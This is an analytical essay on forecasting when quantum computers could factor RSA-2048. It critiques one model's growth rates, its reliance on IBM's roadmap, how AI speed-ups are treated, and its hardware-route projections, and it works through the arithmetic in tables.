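Leaving out a requirement makes the forecast too early or doesn't change it, while leaving out a factor that multiplies with the others makes it too late. Cotra's model may have an omission of each kind. She ignored the growing length of training runs, which Epoch puts at 20% a year and would have added 0.18 e-folds to the total rate. She also had no separate limit on training data. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that her median transformative model would need 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put publicly available text at 3.2 trillion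 tokens. Another reader expected researchers to work around the shortage, and Epoch's later estimate for data spans four orders of magnitude, so it's hard to say how much this omission matters.

Turyshev's first study estimated the mass of a data centre in orbit at 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, excluding the equipment needed to service it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) includes repair robots, spare parts and a reserve satellite, which raises the estimate to between 50 and 75 kilograms per kilowatt. A one-megawatt cluster would need around 400 standard repair and replacement operations a year, most of them planned upgrades. It would also need about 6.6 tonnes of supplies a year, so within about a decade operators would have to launch the original cluster's mass again.

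### The magic-state decision

Grover and colleagues had to make a harder decision about magic states. The surface code can't directly perform some of the gates that Shor's algorithm relies on most, including the Toffoli gate. To perform these gates, the machine prepares special quantum states called magic states and purifies many noisy ones into a few good ones (distillation). *A Resource Comparison of Logical T-State Preparation* (2026) assumes that the machine uses up one magic state for every T gate, a simpler gate that can be used to build a Toffoli. An attack on RSA-2048 would need billions of magic states.

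Magic states clearly meet the test for a separate channel, since a machine that couldn't make them couldn't run the algorithm at any size. Grover and colleagues nevertheless include them in the code-efficiency and logical-qubit channels. They argue that the number of logical qubits is the binding constraint in their model, that nobody has established whether distillation would take even longer, and that recent codes and protocols have reduced the resources it needs.

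In terms of resources, this is reasonable, because making magic states takes qubits and time. *Hardware-Tailored Resource Estimation for Magic-State Distillation on Silicon Spin Qubits* (2026) measures the resources used by multiplying the number of qubits by the time. The RSA-2048 design in *Taming Spacetime Overhead and Design Complexity in Distributed Fault-Tolerant Superconducting Quantum Computation* (2026) includes six magic-state factories in a computation zone of 270 patches, each holding roughly one logical qubit. Even adding all 270 to the 1,400 logical qubits that Grover and colleagues require would move their date by only about two months.

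Time is a little harder to express as a number of qubits. The design in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) is supposed to produce one magic state in every logical cycle, so a cycle can't be shorter than distillation takes. Its designers chose codes for which distillation finishes in time. If it didn't, a builder could probably avoid the delay by using more qubits to run more factories in parallel.

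However, more qubits won't help if the factories don't work. Grover and colleagues list a first hardware demonstration of a factory among the events to watch, and say it could lead them to give distillation its own factor. Until then, distillation has no sensible growth rate, because the required factor compares the target with today's level, which would be zero. A forecaster who thought this risk was serious could estimate a date for the first working factory, then add the time needed to scale it up.

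## Calculating how long each improvement will take

The formula needs a required factor and a growth rate for each channel. Grover and colleagues estimate both for their RSA-2048 model, starting from 2026 and assuming no speed-up from AI:

| Channel | Change needed | F | r | Basis for the rate | τ (years) | Ready in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | about 1 to 1,400 | 1,000 | 1.1 | IBM's roadmap | 6.3 | 2032 |
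| Gate error | about 0.3% to 0.1% | 3 | 0.4 | tenfold improvement in about six years | 2.7 | 2029 |
| Code efficiency | a third of today's overhead | 3 | 0.4 | new codes with 90% less overhead | 2.7 | 2029 |
| Decoder delay | 60 to 1 microseconds | 60 | 1.0 | a decoder 5 to 10 times faster | 4.1 | 2030 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are harder to trust. Three of the four rates come at least partly from a single June 2025 IBM blog post, so the rows are less independent than they look.

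### Checking the inputs

The target of 1,400 logical qubits comes from Gidney's 2025 design. The starting level is about one, so the number must grow by a factor of 1,400, which Grover and colleagues round to 1,000. Without the rounding, the wait would be 6.6 years instead of 6.3.

The rate for gate error has the best evidence because it comes from a measured improvement over a stated period. Accuracy rose from 99% to 99.9% in about six years, which gives a rate of ln(10) / 6 = 0.38 per year. But 99.9% accuracy is an error rate of 0.1%, which is already the target. If gates are that good now, the required factor is 1 and the wait is zero. Perhaps the 99.9% figure describes the best gates, while the factor of 3 describes a typical gate on a large chip. Using a typical gate would be reasonable, since the attack needs the whole chip to work, but Grover and colleagues don't explain the difference.

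The best trapped-ion gates have error rates about ten times lower than the target. However, a typical trapped-ion machine takes a millisecond for each error-correction cycle, a thousand times longer than Gidney assumes. At that speed, breaking RSA-2048 in a week would take 12 million physical qubits even with the lower error rate, according to *The Pinnacle Architecture*. A forecaster therefore can't combine the error rate of trapped ions with the speed of superconducting circuits. Grover and colleagues invite this mistake because their model counts progress from any type of hardware or combination of types.

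Grover and colleagues seem to use the same evidence twice for code efficiency. They base the rate of improvement on a recent 90% (tenfold) reduction in overhead from qLDPC codes, a family of codes that packs more logical qubits into the same hardware than the surface code does. They also base the required factor on qLDPC codes, saying that these leave room for about a tenfold improvement, of which the target needs a factor of three. If both figures describe the same tenfold gain, it can't count as both past and future progress. Requiring the full factor of ten would lengthen the wait to 5.8 years, which is still shorter than the wait for logical qubits.

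The decoder's target may be stricter than the attack requires. If the decoder only had to meet Gidney's ten-microsecond reaction time, it would need to become 6 times faster, which would take 1.8 years. But the starting figure of 60 microseconds may be too low, because decoding takes more computation as the code distance grows, and the attack needs a much larger code than today's demonstrations use.

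### History and single demonstrations

The best source for a rate of improvement is usually a long record of the same quantity. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) reports that technologies improve at rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, but that each one's rate stays roughly constant. It also describes a way to estimate the rate from patents when performance data are scarce.

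These figures make a rate of 1.1 look very high. At that rate, the number of logical qubits triples every year, a growth of 200%. At 65% a year, or about 0.5 e-folds, a thousandfold increase would take nearly 14 years and end in late 2039. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first few doublings are easier when the starting point is one. But a forecaster who assumes a rate this far outside the usual range needs good evidence for it.

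Converting other people's dates into rates can also help clarify where forecasts disagree. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* cites forecasts based on hardware limits that put the breaking of RSA-2048 between the late 2030s and the mid-2040s. With the same required factor, an arrival in 2040 implies about 0.5 e-folds a year. The disagreement with Grover and colleagues is then about whether logical qubits will triple every year or grow by about two thirds.

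The record of logical qubits is too short to settle this. Records of actual attacks would be even more useful, but there are hardly any. Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025) note in *Brace for impact* that nobody has run Shor's algorithm from start to finish on the kind of elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. They have published 20 test problems based on Bitcoin's curve, ranging from 6 to 256 bits, because the older public challenges are too far apart to show progress from year to year. If teams start solving these problems, forecasters could fit a rate to the results. The record would still be incomplete, because it would include only what teams choose to publish.

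A single demonstration is weaker evidence than a record of improvement over time, because it shows the size of an improvement but not how long it took. Grover and colleagues base the decoder's rate partly on Relay-BP, an IBM decoder that is 5 to 10 times faster than earlier ones, a gain of 1.6 to 2.3 e-folds. This gain supports a rate of 1.0 e-folds per year only if it took about two years and similar gains continue at that pace. If each fivefold gain took four years, the rate would be 0.4 and the decoder wouldn't be ready until 2036, four years after the logical qubits.

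The other evidence cited for this rate is a neural-network decoder, but its reported results concern accuracy. It made about 6% fewer errors than the best slow decoder and about 30% fewer than the best real-time one. These results provide little evidence of how quickly decoders will get faster.

### Why a roadmap rate returns the roadmap

Grover and colleagues derive the most important rate in the model from IBM's plan to have about 2,000 logical qubits by 2033. Going from 1 to 2,000 in seven years requires ln(2,000) / 7, or 1.09, e-folds per year. The formula then uses this rate to calculate when the number of logical qubits will reach 1,400. Because 1,400 is most of the way to 2,000 on a logarithmic scale, the answer has to be shortly before 2033.

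Changing the starting number makes little difference, provided that the forecaster also recalculates the rate:

| Logical qubits in 2026 | Rate needed to reach 2,000 by 2033 | Years until 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 6.2 |

Starting with a hundred times more qubits brings the date forward by only half a year. Keeping the rate at 1.1 would bring it forward by about four years, but the machine would then have far more than 2,000 logical qubits by 2033. That forecast is coherent, but IBM's roadmap is no longer evidence for it.

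The 2032 forecast is therefore IBM's plan with some rounding. If IBM reached 2,000 three years late, in 2036, the date for 1,400 would be 2.9 years later.

This also affects how much support the model gets from other forecasts. Grover and colleagues say their dates are consistent with five independent forecasts, standards timelines and vendor roadmaps. One of the five is IBM's roadmap, but IBM supplied the rate, so agreement with it can't count as support. Another is the work of Gidney and Google, which supplied the target.

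Roadmaps are still worth using because a company knows what it has designed and how much money it has, and because logical qubits have too little history to offer an obvious alternative. But companies also publish roadmaps to attract customers and investors, so a forecaster should say plainly that the result depends on the company keeping to its schedule. The quantum advantage calculator makes this fairly easy, because it comes with roadmaps from IBM, Google, IonQ and Pasqal, and users can edit any that look too ambitious. Past the last published milestone, its default assumption is that exponential growth continues at the same rate.

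### When the requirement falls

So far the target has stayed still while the machine improved. If the requirement also falls, at a rate of s e-folds per year, the gap closes from both sides:

**τ = ln(F) / (r + s)**

This follows from the original formula. After t years, the machine has improved by a factor of e<sup>rt</sup> and the requirement has shrunk by a factor of e<sup>st</sup>, so the machine meets the requirement when e<sup>(r + s)t</sup> equals F.

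The estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor RSA-2048 fell from 20 million in 2019 to 897,864 in 2025, a factor of 22 in six years, or about 0.5 e-folds a year. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives a fall from roughly a billion to a million between 2010 and 2025, which is a similar rate of 0.46 e-folds a year.

Very little of the fall since 2019 comes from allowing a run of about five days instead of eight hours. Gidney and Ekerå also estimated the requirements for a slower version of their design, which takes six days and still needs 16 million qubits. Comparing that version with the five-day design gives a fall of 0.48 e-folds a year.

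Most of the reduction in qubits needed comes from three techniques that Gidney combined in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. The first replaces arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number with many small calculations, each using a prime of about 22 bits, so the machine never has to hold the full-length number. The second stores idle logical qubits more densely, and the third makes magic states in less space.

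Progress has been less regular than the average rate suggests. Gidney lists no estimates with comparable hardware assumptions between his 2019 and 2025 papers. A forecaster in 2024 who looked at the previous five years would have concluded that s was zero, then seen the estimate fall by a factor of more than 20 a year later. The estimate also rose from 620 million qubits in 2010 to a billion in 2012, although the 2012 design was about nine times faster.

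### The lower estimates of 2026

Several estimates from 2026 are far below 897,864, but they assume different machines:

| Design | Physical qubits | Run time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney's 2025 design | 897,864 | about 5 days | links to nearest neighbours, 0.1% errors |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | 139,000 | 1 week | links to ten others, 0.1% errors |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | under 100,000 | 1 month | links to ten others, 0.1% errors |
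| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | about 45,000 | at least 3.14 days | an hour between bit flips |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3.14 days | about 100 years between bit flips |

The Pinnacle design needs only 53,000 qubits if the error rate is ten times lower. Its figures are from February 2026 and may be out of date, since *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites a version 1.2 from October. The atomic processor design needs about half a million qubits, spread over linked modules.

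Cat qubits suppress bit flips, errors in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. The most efficient design assumes that a qubit goes about a century without one. The cat-qubit team acknowledges that this is far longer than anyone has measured. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits. If bit flips happened about once an hour, the design would need an extra layer of error correction, which would double the number of qubits.

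Taken together, these designs show a 40-fold fall between May 2025 and October 2026, or 2.6 e-folds a year. Using that rate as s in the formula would be a serious mistake, because much of the fall comes from assuming better hardware that still has to be built. A forecast for cat qubits needs fewer qubits, but it adds another channel, the time between bit flips, and has to start from the number of cat qubits in today's machines.

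Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* avoids this problem by comparing only estimates with similar hardware assumptions. It notes that nobody has simulated Pinnacle's error-correcting codes extensively or found an efficient decoder for them. For breaking elliptic-curve encryption, it considers a simpler machine with half a million qubits better understood and probably more feasible. Limiting the comparison this way seems right for forecasting a particular route, but a forecast of the first successful attack by any route has to consider all of them.

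Some improvements mainly shorten the run rather than reduce the number of qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), for example, uses language models to search for circuits with fewer Toffoli gates than the 2019 design's 2.7 billion. Using fewer gates helps with the qubit requirement only if the attacker has time to spare and can use it to run the computation on a smaller machine.

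### Physical evidence for a logical target

Grover and colleagues confuse physical and logical qubits in their explanation, though not in their calculation. They call the channel "physical qubit count" in one table and "logical qubit count" in the next. They say the resource estimate determines the channel's required factor and illustrate this with the fall in physical qubits since 2019, but the factor they use, 1,000, is a number of logical qubits.

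The distinction matters because the number of logical qubits required has fallen more slowly than the number of physical qubits. The logical qubit requirement fell from about 6,190 in 2019 to 1,399 in 2025, or 0.25 e-folds a year. The rest of the fall in physical qubits came from needing fewer of them per logical qubit, including those used for routing and magic states. This ratio fell from about 3,200 to 640, or another 0.27 e-folds a year.

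With a fixed target, the logical qubits take 6.3 years to reach the threshold. Using the logical rate of 0.25 for s reduces this to 6.91 / (1.1 + 0.25), or 5.1 years, and puts the date in early 2031. Using the physical rate of 0.5 would count better codes twice, because they reduce the number of physical qubits behind each logical one, and IBM's planned growth in logical qubits already relies on them. The forecast would then be too early, at 4.3 years and a date in 2030.

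Grover and colleagues seem to make this mistake in their wording. They say that better codes lower the qubit-count target and that AI could bring the date forward this way. But the algorithm needs 1,400 logical qubits whichever code is used. A better code only helps engineers reach that number sooner, so its effect belongs in the growth rate.

They also say that the model explicitly accounts for the moving target, but their formula has no term for it. Instead, they propose re-estimating the inputs at least once a year. That's a sensible way to maintain a forecast, but the published date of 2032 is still based on a fixed target.

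This may be a good assumption for logical qubits. The October 2026 cat-qubit design uses 1,433, slightly more than Gidney's design does. Both designs use a method that needs at least about half as many logical qubits as the key has bits, or 1,024 for RSA-2048. Reaching that limit would save only 0.3 years. Going lower would take a new idea, which is possible. Many researchers assumed that an attack needed at least one logical qubit per bit of the key, until Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way around this in 2024.

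A forecaster could also do the calculation in physical qubits. Going from about 1,100 today to 897,864 is an increase of roughly 800 times. If the requirement kept falling at 0.5 e-folds a year, the number of physical qubits would have to grow by 0.55 e-folds a year, doubling about every 15 months, to meet it in 2032. This version relies on continued progress in algorithms and codes, while the logical version relies on IBM. Doing both would be a useful check, as long as the forecaster doesn't combine the growth rate from one with the falling requirement from the other.

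### When a rival improves too

Some technologies have to beat a competitor that is also getting better. If the competitor improves at c e-folds per year, the gap closes more slowly:

**τ = ln(F) / (r − c)**

If c equals r, the gap never closes, and if c is larger, the gap grows. This matters a great deal for commercial uses of quantum computers, though not for RSA-2048, which ordinary computers are nowhere near factoring. The quantum advantage calculator estimates when a quantum computer will solve a problem faster than an ordinary computer that costs about the same. In one of its examples, the cost of quantum operations falls by 30% a year and the cost of classical ones by 20%. These are rates of 0.36 and 0.22, so the gap closes at only 0.13 e-folds a year.

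Suppose a quantum operation starts out costing 100 times as much as a classical one, and its cost falls by 30% a year. If classical costs stayed constant, quantum operations would match them in 13 years. If classical costs fall by 20% a year, it takes 34 years, and if they fall by 25% a year, it takes 67. A small error in the rival technology's rate can therefore shift the forecast by decades, especially when the two rates are close. In such cases, it's probably better to report that the date is very uncertain than to give a central estimate.

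Benson and Magee tested the crossover method on a case with a much weaker rival. They compared sending music over the internet with posting CDs, using the number of albums that a dollar could deliver. A CD in a sleeve weighs less than an ounce, so posting one cost the price of a basic stamp, which had little room to fall. Internet delivery gained from both cheaper bandwidth and better compression, and their rates of improvement add together.

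### Growth that slows down

The formula assumes a constant rate, but growth slows over the course of IBM's roadmap. Reaching the target of about 200 logical qubits by 2029 requires 1.77 e-folds a year for three years, while going from there to 2,000 by 2033 requires only 0.58 e-folds a year. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are averages and that growth is likely to be fastest in the early years.

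For a target of 1,400 logical qubits, uneven growth hardly changes the date. The uneven path reaches it after 6.4 years and the smooth one after 6.7, because both reach 2,000 at the same time. The shape of the path matters more when the target lies beyond the roadmap. The 2019 design needs 6,190, which would take eight years at the average rate but nine if growth continued at the slower, later rate.

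The difference between the smooth curve and IBM's plan also affects how a forecaster should read early results. IBM plans to reach 200 logical qubits in 2029, but the smooth curve passes through only 26 that year. A machine with 26 would therefore appear to be on schedule while being far behind IBM's plan. If growth then continued at 0.58 e-folds a year, the count wouldn't reach 1,400 until late 2035. A machine with 200 in 2029 would look like a huge acceleration on the smooth curve, even though IBM had only met its target.

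Growth can also slow because it is approaching a limit. The usual model for this is an S-curve, in which growth is exponential at first and then levels off below a ceiling. If the starting level is tiny and the target is a fraction k of the ceiling, the time needed becomes

**τ = (ln(F) − ln(1 − k)) / r**

The second term is the extra wait that the ceiling causes:

| Target as a share of the ceiling | Extra wait at r = 1.1 |
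|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years |
| 90% | 2.1 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years |
| 100% or more | never arrives |

A ceiling therefore makes little difference unless the target is close to it. But early data don't show where the ceiling is. When an exponential trend has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the corresponding S-curve is only about 9% below the exponential, and few records of a new technology are precise enough to show that difference. A forecaster has to look for physical or practical limits instead.

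The size of a single module may temporarily limit how large quantum computers can get. The atomic processor's designers believe that a machine with several hundred thousand qubits will have to consist of linked modules. If so, machine size could level off well before an attack is possible, then grow again once engineers can link modules. A growth rate fitted to single modules would not account for this delay, and a rate fitted during the delay would underestimate the growth after it.

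Benson and Magee use an S-curve for the share of people who have adopted a technology and an exponential curve for its performance. They find that adoption begins to climb steeply around the time the new technology's performance catches up with the old one's. In their model, most customers switch later than that. A forecaster shouldn't assume that performance gains will slow just because adoption follows an S-curve.

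Dallaire-Demers and colleagues warn that progress can also be abrupt. Error correction makes this plausible, because once gate error rates are below the threshold, a moderately larger machine can run far longer computations. The number of usable logical qubits could therefore stay near zero for years and then jump. The formula might still give roughly the right date, but a lack of visible progress in the meantime would be poor evidence that the machine will arrive later than forecast.

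## Finding the slowest improvement and what a speed-up changes

Sorting the four channel times for RSA-2048 shows which channel sets the date and how much slack the others have:

| Channel | Time needed (years) | Slack (years) | Assumed rate | Lowest rate that keeps the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 6.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Decoder delay | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Gate error | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
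| Code efficiency | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 |

The last column is probably the more useful measure of slack. Gate errors could fall at less than half the assumed rate without delaying the machine, so the difficulty of reconciling that channel's inputs hardly matters. But the decoder becomes the slowest channel if its delay shrinks about a third more slowly than assumed, and there is little evidence for its rate. After checking the slowest channel, a forecaster should therefore check the one with the least slack.

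A channel's slack also depends on the binding channel. If IBM's roadmap slipped by three years, the other three channels would each gain about three years of slack, even though nothing about them had changed.

### How much a speed-up can save

If decoders improve twice as fast as assumed, a fast enough decoder arrives in early 2028 instead of 2030. The logical qubits still take until 2032, so the overall arrival date doesn't change.

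Faster growth in logical qubits does bring the date forward, until the decoder becomes the slowest channel. The two channels tie when the acceleration factor for qubits is

**A = 6.28 / 4.09 = 1.53**

Speeding up only the slowest improvement, here the qubits, can bring the arrival date forward by at most 2.2 years, because the next slowest improvement reaches its threshold 2.2 years before the qubits do. Any further speed-up makes the qubits reach their threshold sooner but doesn't change the arrival date.

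Grover and colleagues give each channel a range of acceleration factors to represent help from AI:

| Channel | Low | Central | High | Years at central | Years at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Decoder delay | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Gate error | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Code efficiency | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

To get dates, they put the qubit factors into the formula for logical qubits and report about 2031 at 1.3 and about 2029 at 2.0. The first date is right, but the second overlooks the decoder. Rerunning all four channels gives:

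| What speeds up | Qubits (years) | Decoder (years) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3 | 4.1 | 2032.3 |
| Decoder × 2 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2032.3 |
| Qubits × 1.3 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2030.8 |
| Qubits × 1.53 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2030.1 |
| Qubits × 2 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2030.1 |
| Qubits × 10 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2030.1 |
| Qubits × 2 and decoder × 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2029.1 |
| All four at their high values | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2029.1 |

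Multiplying the growth rate of logical qubits by two or by ten gives the same date, early 2030. Reaching 2029.1 also requires a decoder speed-up of about 1.3. That is the central value for the decoder, so 2029 is a fair result for a scenario in which AI speeds up everything, but Grover and colleagues wrongly attribute it to speeding up the binding channel alone. The corrected date of early 2030 is also closer to the aggressive scenario in their other model, which reaches RSA-2048 by about 2030.

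The machine could arrive much earlier than 2029 only if every improvement sped up. Gate errors and code efficiency will each take 2.7 years to reach their thresholds without acceleration, so the machine can't arrive before late 2028 unless both also improve faster.

### The evidence that AI speeds things up

The acceleration factors apply only to engineering. Grover and colleagues assume AI improves chip fabrication and layout, the control pulses that drive gates, error-correcting codes, and decoders. They assume it doesn't change the error-correction threshold, the physical limits on how long qubits hold information, or how the number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows with key size.

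The paper describes every factor as calibrated to a measured machine-learning speed-up, but the only machine-learning measurement it gives is of the neural-network decoder's accuracy. For logical qubits it cites company roadmaps, and for gates it cites a demonstration of today's error rates. It also sets a sensible rule that a channel with no measured speed-up should get a factor of 1. Under that rule, logical qubits get a factor of 1, and the date stays at 2032 whatever happens in the other channels.

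The rule may prove too cautious, since AI could speed up fabrication before anyone measures the effect. But the 2031 and 2029 dates still depend on an assumption about AI, and no one has measured AI's effect on fabrication, the channel that matters most.

Even a good measurement can be hard to convert into an acceleration factor. The factor multiplies the rate in every year, whereas a better decoder is a one-off gain that saves ln(gain) / r years. The neural-network decoder's 30% reduction in errors is a 1.43-fold improvement, or 0.36 e-folds. If all of that counted towards the code-efficiency channel, it would save 0.9 years. The central factor of 1.4 implies an extra 0.16 e-folds every year, so AI would have to produce another gain as large as the decoder's about every 2.2 years, on top of the progress people would make without it.

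Grover and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that AI's strongest measured contributions are in decoding, calibration and code design. None of these is the slowest improvement, so progress in them can't move the date on its own. The same is true of the language-model search for circuits with fewer Toffoli gates, because it mainly shortens the run.

AI could still help indirectly by reducing the number of qubits the attack needs, but the reduction would have to be very large to match the effect of doubling the growth rate. Doubling the rate r halves the channel time, ln(F) / r, and so does replacing the required factor F with its square root. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so the attack would have to need about 44 logical qubits instead of 1,400, which is far below the minimum for the method that current designs use. The indirect effect looks more plausible in a forecast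 that counts physical qubits, because that requirement has fallen faster, but Grover and colleagues don't show that AI caused any of the fall.

Neutral-atom machines provide some more direct evidence about qubit numbers. They use single atoms as qubits and hold each one in a tightly focused laser beam called an optical tweezer. Loading the tweezers is partly random and can leave nearly half of them empty, so operators have to move atoms to fill the gaps. *Phase-Stable Hologram Updates for Large-Scale Neutral-Atom Array Reconfiguration* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues on using AI to assemble gap-free arrays of thousands of atoms.

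This shows AI helping with an obstacle to larger arrays, but it doesn't supply an acceleration factor. Estimating one would require comparing how fast arrays have grown with AI to how fast they would have grown without it. Conventional engineering is improving assembly too. In *Efficient Assembly of a Defect-Free Quantum Register of 1024 Neutral-Atom Qubits*, Sturm, Mittenbühler and colleagues (2026) use up to 50 moving tweezers at once to fill a grid of 32 by 32 atoms. Faster atom assembly also can't speed up the logical-qubit channel as Grover and colleagues have calibrated it, because its rate comes from IBM's plans for superconducting chips.

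### When one component holds back a whole technology

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives a result similar to the largest-time rule from a model of how technologies become cheaper.

In their model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost, and the total cost is the sum. Engineers improve it by trial and error:

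1. They pick a component at random.
2. They draw new random costs for that component and for every component that depends on it.
3. They keep the change only if the total cost of that group falls.

If every change affects d components, the total cost after a large number of attempts t is roughly proportional to

**t<sup>−1/(γd)</sup>**

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. When γd is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. When γd is 3, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by only about 20%, a figure that is common in industrial data. More connected designs improve more slowly because a random change is less likely to benefit four components taken together than one on its own.

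In real designs, some components are more connected than others. Each component then improves at the speed of the easiest change that affects it. The whole technology eventually improves at the speed of its slowest component, because the costs of the faster components shrink until the slowest one accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost.

McNerney and colleagues also simulated designs with seven components. When one component was much harder to improve than the rest, the total cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. After each drop, the next slowest component mattered for a while, much as the decoder takes over from the logical qubits. When four components were equally slow, the cost fell smoothly. If this carries over to quantum computers, progress should be less regular when one channel is clearly binding than when several are nearly tied.

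The model adds the components' times together, so speeding up a fast component still lowers the total a little. Under the largest-time rule, speeding up a channel that isn't the slowest doesn't change the arrival date.

The error rate of a quantum gate is a real example of the additive kind. Jin, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Universal Quantum Gates in a Cryogenic Atom Array*, measured a two-qubit error rate of 0.24%, give or take 0.08 percentage points, for neutral atoms inside a chamber cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. The gate briefly excites atoms to a high-energy Rydberg state, in which neighbouring atoms interact strongly. At room temperature, thermal radiation shortens the life of that state and causes much of the error. The cold chamber largely removes this problem, which leaves the motion of the atoms as the main source. The team simulated how the errors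 would change with further improvements:

| Source of error | Errors per 10,000 gates now | With colder atoms | Also with a stronger, less noisy laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion of the atoms | 12.6 | 2.26 | 0.76 |
| Decay of the Rydberg state | 2.7 | 2.68 | 1.59 |
| Imperfect interaction between atoms | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Laser noise | 2.0 | 2.06 | 0.55 |
| Total | 19.6 | 7.10 | 3.06 |

Eliminating laser noise alone would reduce the total by only a tenth, while colder atoms would reduce it by almost two thirds. Rydberg decay would then be the largest source again.

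A component that exceeds the threshold by itself acts more like a separate channel, because it has to improve even if the others are eliminated. If the target is ten errors per 10,000 gates, atomic motion alone exceeds it at the present laser power. The atoms would have to be colder, or the gate faster so that they have less time to move.

McNerney and colleagues' formula suggests that if AI lets a field make ten times as many attempts as it otherwise would, the cost ends up ten times lower when γd is 1, but only 1.8 times lower when γd is 4. The components that were already slowest therefore benefit least. The gain is lasting but one-off, and the long-run rate of improvement doesn't change unless the number of attempts also starts growing faster. These results depend on treating innovation as random trial and error, and McNerney and colleagues note that an intelligent designer should do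 better.

### Choosing between routes

So far there has been one list of channels, but several types of hardware could break RSA-2048, and each is a separate route with its own channel times. An attacker needs only one of them to work. The forecast therefore takes the largest time within each route, then the earliest date among the routes:

**T = earliest of (latest channel in route 1, latest channel in route 2, …)**

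Reversing the order, by taking the earliest date for each channel across all hardware and then the latest of those dates, gives a date that is either the same or too early. That date is for a machine built from the most advanced parts of different machines, which may not be compatible.

*Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (Le Régent, 2025) provides the data for a simple example. Le Régent fitted exponential trends to about 25 years of experiments and projected when each type of hardware would have both 10,000 physical qubits and an error rate below 0.1% when entangling two qubits. He calls this utility scale but concedes that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Most designs for breaking RSA-2048 need many more qubits, although Grover and colleagues cite a 2026 design from Caltech that would run Shor's algorithm on as few as 10,000 atoms.

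| Hardware | Best error (year) | Error halves every | Error ready | Most qubits (year) | Qubits double every | Qubits ready | Both ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral atoms | 0.20% (2023) | 2.3 years | 2025 | 6,100 (2024) | 1.4 years | 2024 | 2025 |
| Superconducting circuits | 0.30% (2020) | 2.6 years | 2024 | 127 (2023) | 2.6 years | 2039 | 2039 |
| Semiconductor spins | 0.35% (2022) | 1.2 years | 2024 | 6 (2022) | 2.6 years | 2050 | 2050 |
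| Ion traps | 0.03% (2024) | 2.4 years | 2024 | 100 (2023) | 5.0 years | 2056 | 2056 |

The earliest forecast arrival date is 2025, for neutral atoms. Le Régent works for Pasqal, which builds neutral-atom computers, but his data and code are public, and the result follows from the trends he fitted.

For ion traps, his text gives 2038, but his table gives 2056. Going from 100 qubits to 10,000 takes log<sub>2</sub>(100), or 6.64, doublings. At 5.0 years each, they end 33 years after 2023, so the table is right. In the text, he may have used the trend for ion-trap errors, which halve every 2.4 years, instead of the trend for qubits. That gives 6.64 × 2.4, or 15.9, years, which ends just before 2039. Dropping the fraction of a year, as he seems to do in his table, gives 2038.

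Which speed-ups matter depends on the route. Ion traps met the error threshold in 2024, so better gates wouldn't bring their date forward, while doubling the growth rate of their qubit numbers would bring it from 2056 to about 2039. For neutral atoms, the error rate and the number of qubits reach their thresholds about four months apart, so faster improvement in the error rate alone would save at most four months.

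Slower routes also have a kind of slack. In this projection, superconducting circuits are 14 years behind neutral atoms and would have to add qubits about seven times as fast to arrive first. A smaller speed-up wouldn't change the date of the first machine, but it would still be valuable if neutral atoms turned out not to work, because the forecast would then use the next route's date.

The dates also depend on which machines are in the dataset. The largest superconducting machine Le Régent uses for the projection has 127 qubits. If the projection instead starts from 1,100 qubits in 2026, about the size of the largest machines that *Quantum Horizon* reports, the same growth rate gives 2034 instead of 2039.

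### Whether neutral atoms met the 2025 projection

As of October 2026, the highest raw fidelity for a two-qubit gate between neutral atoms was 99.85%, according to a comparison by Jin and colleagues that covers atoms held in optical tweezers. That is an error rate of 0.15%, so no machine of this kind had met the error threshold, and therefore none had met both thresholds at once.

Qubit numbers came closer to the threshold. Neff (2026), in *Massive Quantum Leap*, reports that a Caltech team trapped 6,100 atoms and showed that they could work as qubits. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Trapping 11 thousand atoms in a tweezer array*, have since trapped more than 10,000. Trapping alone doesn't meet the threshold, because Le Régent counts atoms only in systems that can read out individual sites and control the atoms' internal states.

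The number of traps is an even looser measure. Sturm and colleagues demonstrated arrays with more than 3,500 traps, but their largest gap-free register has 1,024 atoms. A reported trap count could therefore be more than three times the number of atoms available for a computation.

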